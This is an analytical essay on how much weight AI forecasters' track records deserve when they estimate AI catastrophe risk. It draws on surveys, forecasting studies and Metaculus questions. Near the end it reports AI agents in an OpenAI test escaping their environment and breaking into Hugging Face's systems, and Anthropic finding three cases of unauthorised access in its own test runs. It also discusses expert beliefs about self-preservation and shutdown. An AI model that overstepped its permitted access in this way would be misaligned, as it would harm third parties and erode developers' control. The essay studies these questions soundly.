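*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) makes the strongest argument for giving weight to people who predicted AI progress. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress are less believable when they dismiss AI as hype. A crowd that is repeatedly right probably understands something about what drives progress.

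Hickman's argument is most convincing when a low risk estimate depends on slow progress. Suppose a sceptic gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and puts the risk at 5% if it does, for an overall risk of 0.5%. If the capability arrives in 2028, the overall risk by the sceptic's own estimates rises tenfold to 5%. The argument is much weaker against Rosenberg's sceptics, who already expected powerful AI and thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

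Hickman also argues that people should say in advance how an event would change their estimates. In one example, someone puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

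Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting ordinary questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophe. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe them. The comparison is too harsh, because AI capabilities and AI catastrophes at least involve the same technology. But accuracy has often not carried over even between much closer subjects. For example, subject experts beat superforecasters on AI benchmarks, but virologists did worse than superforecasters on the laboratory trial.

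Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory to base their numbers on. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using AI catastrophe forecasts to justify restrictions on people who could reasonably reject the numbers, but not to such forecasts as research or for private decisions.

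One reader replied that this uncertainty also applies to the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, since that is also a prediction about an event with no precedent. If a good record can't support a high risk estimate, it can't support that claim either. The essay gives good reasons to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

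In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) think AI researchers can make educated guesses because they know the technology, but may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI. They call researchers' predictions "one important piece of the puzzle" and not a reliable guide to the truth. Their own results support this caution, because changing only the wording of the question doubled the estimated wait for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of it put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

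Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI has resolved, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. They cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. That analysis predates modern language models. Sarma and colleagues also see no evidence on how to weigh knowledge of AI against forecasting skill.

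On balance, if a forecaster has a good record on AI capabilities, their predictions of when capabilities will arrive deserve substantial weight, but their estimates of the risk those capabilities would pose if they arrived deserve only a little more weight than they would otherwise. The risk estimates would deserve more if one of the forecaster's past successes had depended on the same reasoning.

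### Why researchers say they disagree

The reasons researchers give for disagreeing are mostly about conditional risk. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, while those in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control. The first group tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off. The table gives average agreement with five of the nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

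| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |

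Only one of the nine statements, that AGI is far away, is directly about when AGI will arrive. Academics and industry respondents differed by less than half a point on every statement. The published averages are consistent with a group of only 14 people from industry, so differences this small could be due to chance. Safety researchers were much more worried than either group, but their averages are consistent with a group of only seven, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field worked. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

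The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better should come first. But the unfamiliarity may not explain the lack of concern, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and someone can know a theory well and still reject it.

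Rosenberg and colleagues found a deeper difference in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants looked to the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of large mammals after humans reached most continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Benchmark forecasts rarely test this kind of reasoning, because extending a trend is often enough to get them right.

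### Forecasts that can carry over

Skill at predicting when AI will reach one milestone is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, as even Narayanan and Kapoor accept. But a forecast is useful for policy only if its milestone is relevant to policy. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but thought it had little bearing on policy because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

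Governments can use timing forecasts without accepting anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing without help software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters with good records can help estimate when AI will reach these triggers.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the typical forecast of when AI would reach one danger threshold, matching top virologists on a test, was more than five years too late. A government that relied on that forecast to schedule new safeguards for 2030 would have introduced them too late. If it had tied the safeguards to the test result instead, it could have acted in 2025.

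Predicting when AI will cross a capability threshold doesn't show how dangerous crossing it would be. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that half of the beginners in a repeat of the laboratory trial completed its core tasks with AI's help. Their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 1.3%, compared with 0.3% if only 5% of beginners succeeded. A repeat trial could measure the success rate, but it couldn't test either outbreak estimate.

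### Unauthorised actions by AI agents as test questions

Events between a benchmark result and a catastrophe can give some evidence about conditional risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that their actions would have been a serious crime if a person had done them. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

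Forecasters had expected such an event, but later. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a 95% chance that someone would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033. In July 2025, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) gave a median date of July 2028 for access outside an AI's designated environment. By November 2025, with 16 forecasters, the median had moved to November 2028, with a 25% chance of the event before April 2027. If the July 2026 incident meets the question's rules, it came 28 months before that median, and forecasters made the same kind of error as they did on benchmarks, though these groups were tiny.

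*The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) argues that people who warned of an escape were right, so their other predictions are now more likely to come true. How much more likely depends on how probable the other side thought an escape was. Suppose someone gives the "agent" view a 20% chance of being right, with a conditional risk of 20%, and the "tool" view an 80% chance, with a conditional risk of 0.5%. Their combined conditional risk is 4.4%. If they thought an escape by the end of 2026 had a 60% chance on the agent view and a 20% chance on the tool view, the July incident should raise the combined figure to 8.9%. If they gave it a 50% chance on the tool view, because careless testing could also cause an escape, the figure would rise only to 5.0%.

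Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits the incident if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals of its own. An agent that breaks rules to finish its assigned task is evidence that developers have trouble controlling such systems, but weaker evidence that an AI would try to take power for its own purposes.

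Pueyo's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone probably fell after the incident, because companies and governments seemed to be reacting at last. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI forecasts influence investment and regulation, and so change the outcomes they predict. If an accurate warning leads people to prevent a catastrophe, the person who gave it may look wrong afterwards.

The Metaculus forecasts don't separate industry from academia, and neither sector seems to have published dated group forecasts of an escape. The closest claim by a named forecaster came from Miles Brundage, an independent forecaster, and was about AI becoming able to cause a very serious incident. Its deadline passed about six months before the Hugging Face attack.

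New questions could record each forecaster's employer. On Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had copied any of OpenAI's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. A "no" will be hard to interpret, because confirmation depends on what investigators find and disclose. It would be better to ask how many hours a company takes to notice the next escape, as judged by an outside investigator. Pueyo notes that it took days to notice the one in July.
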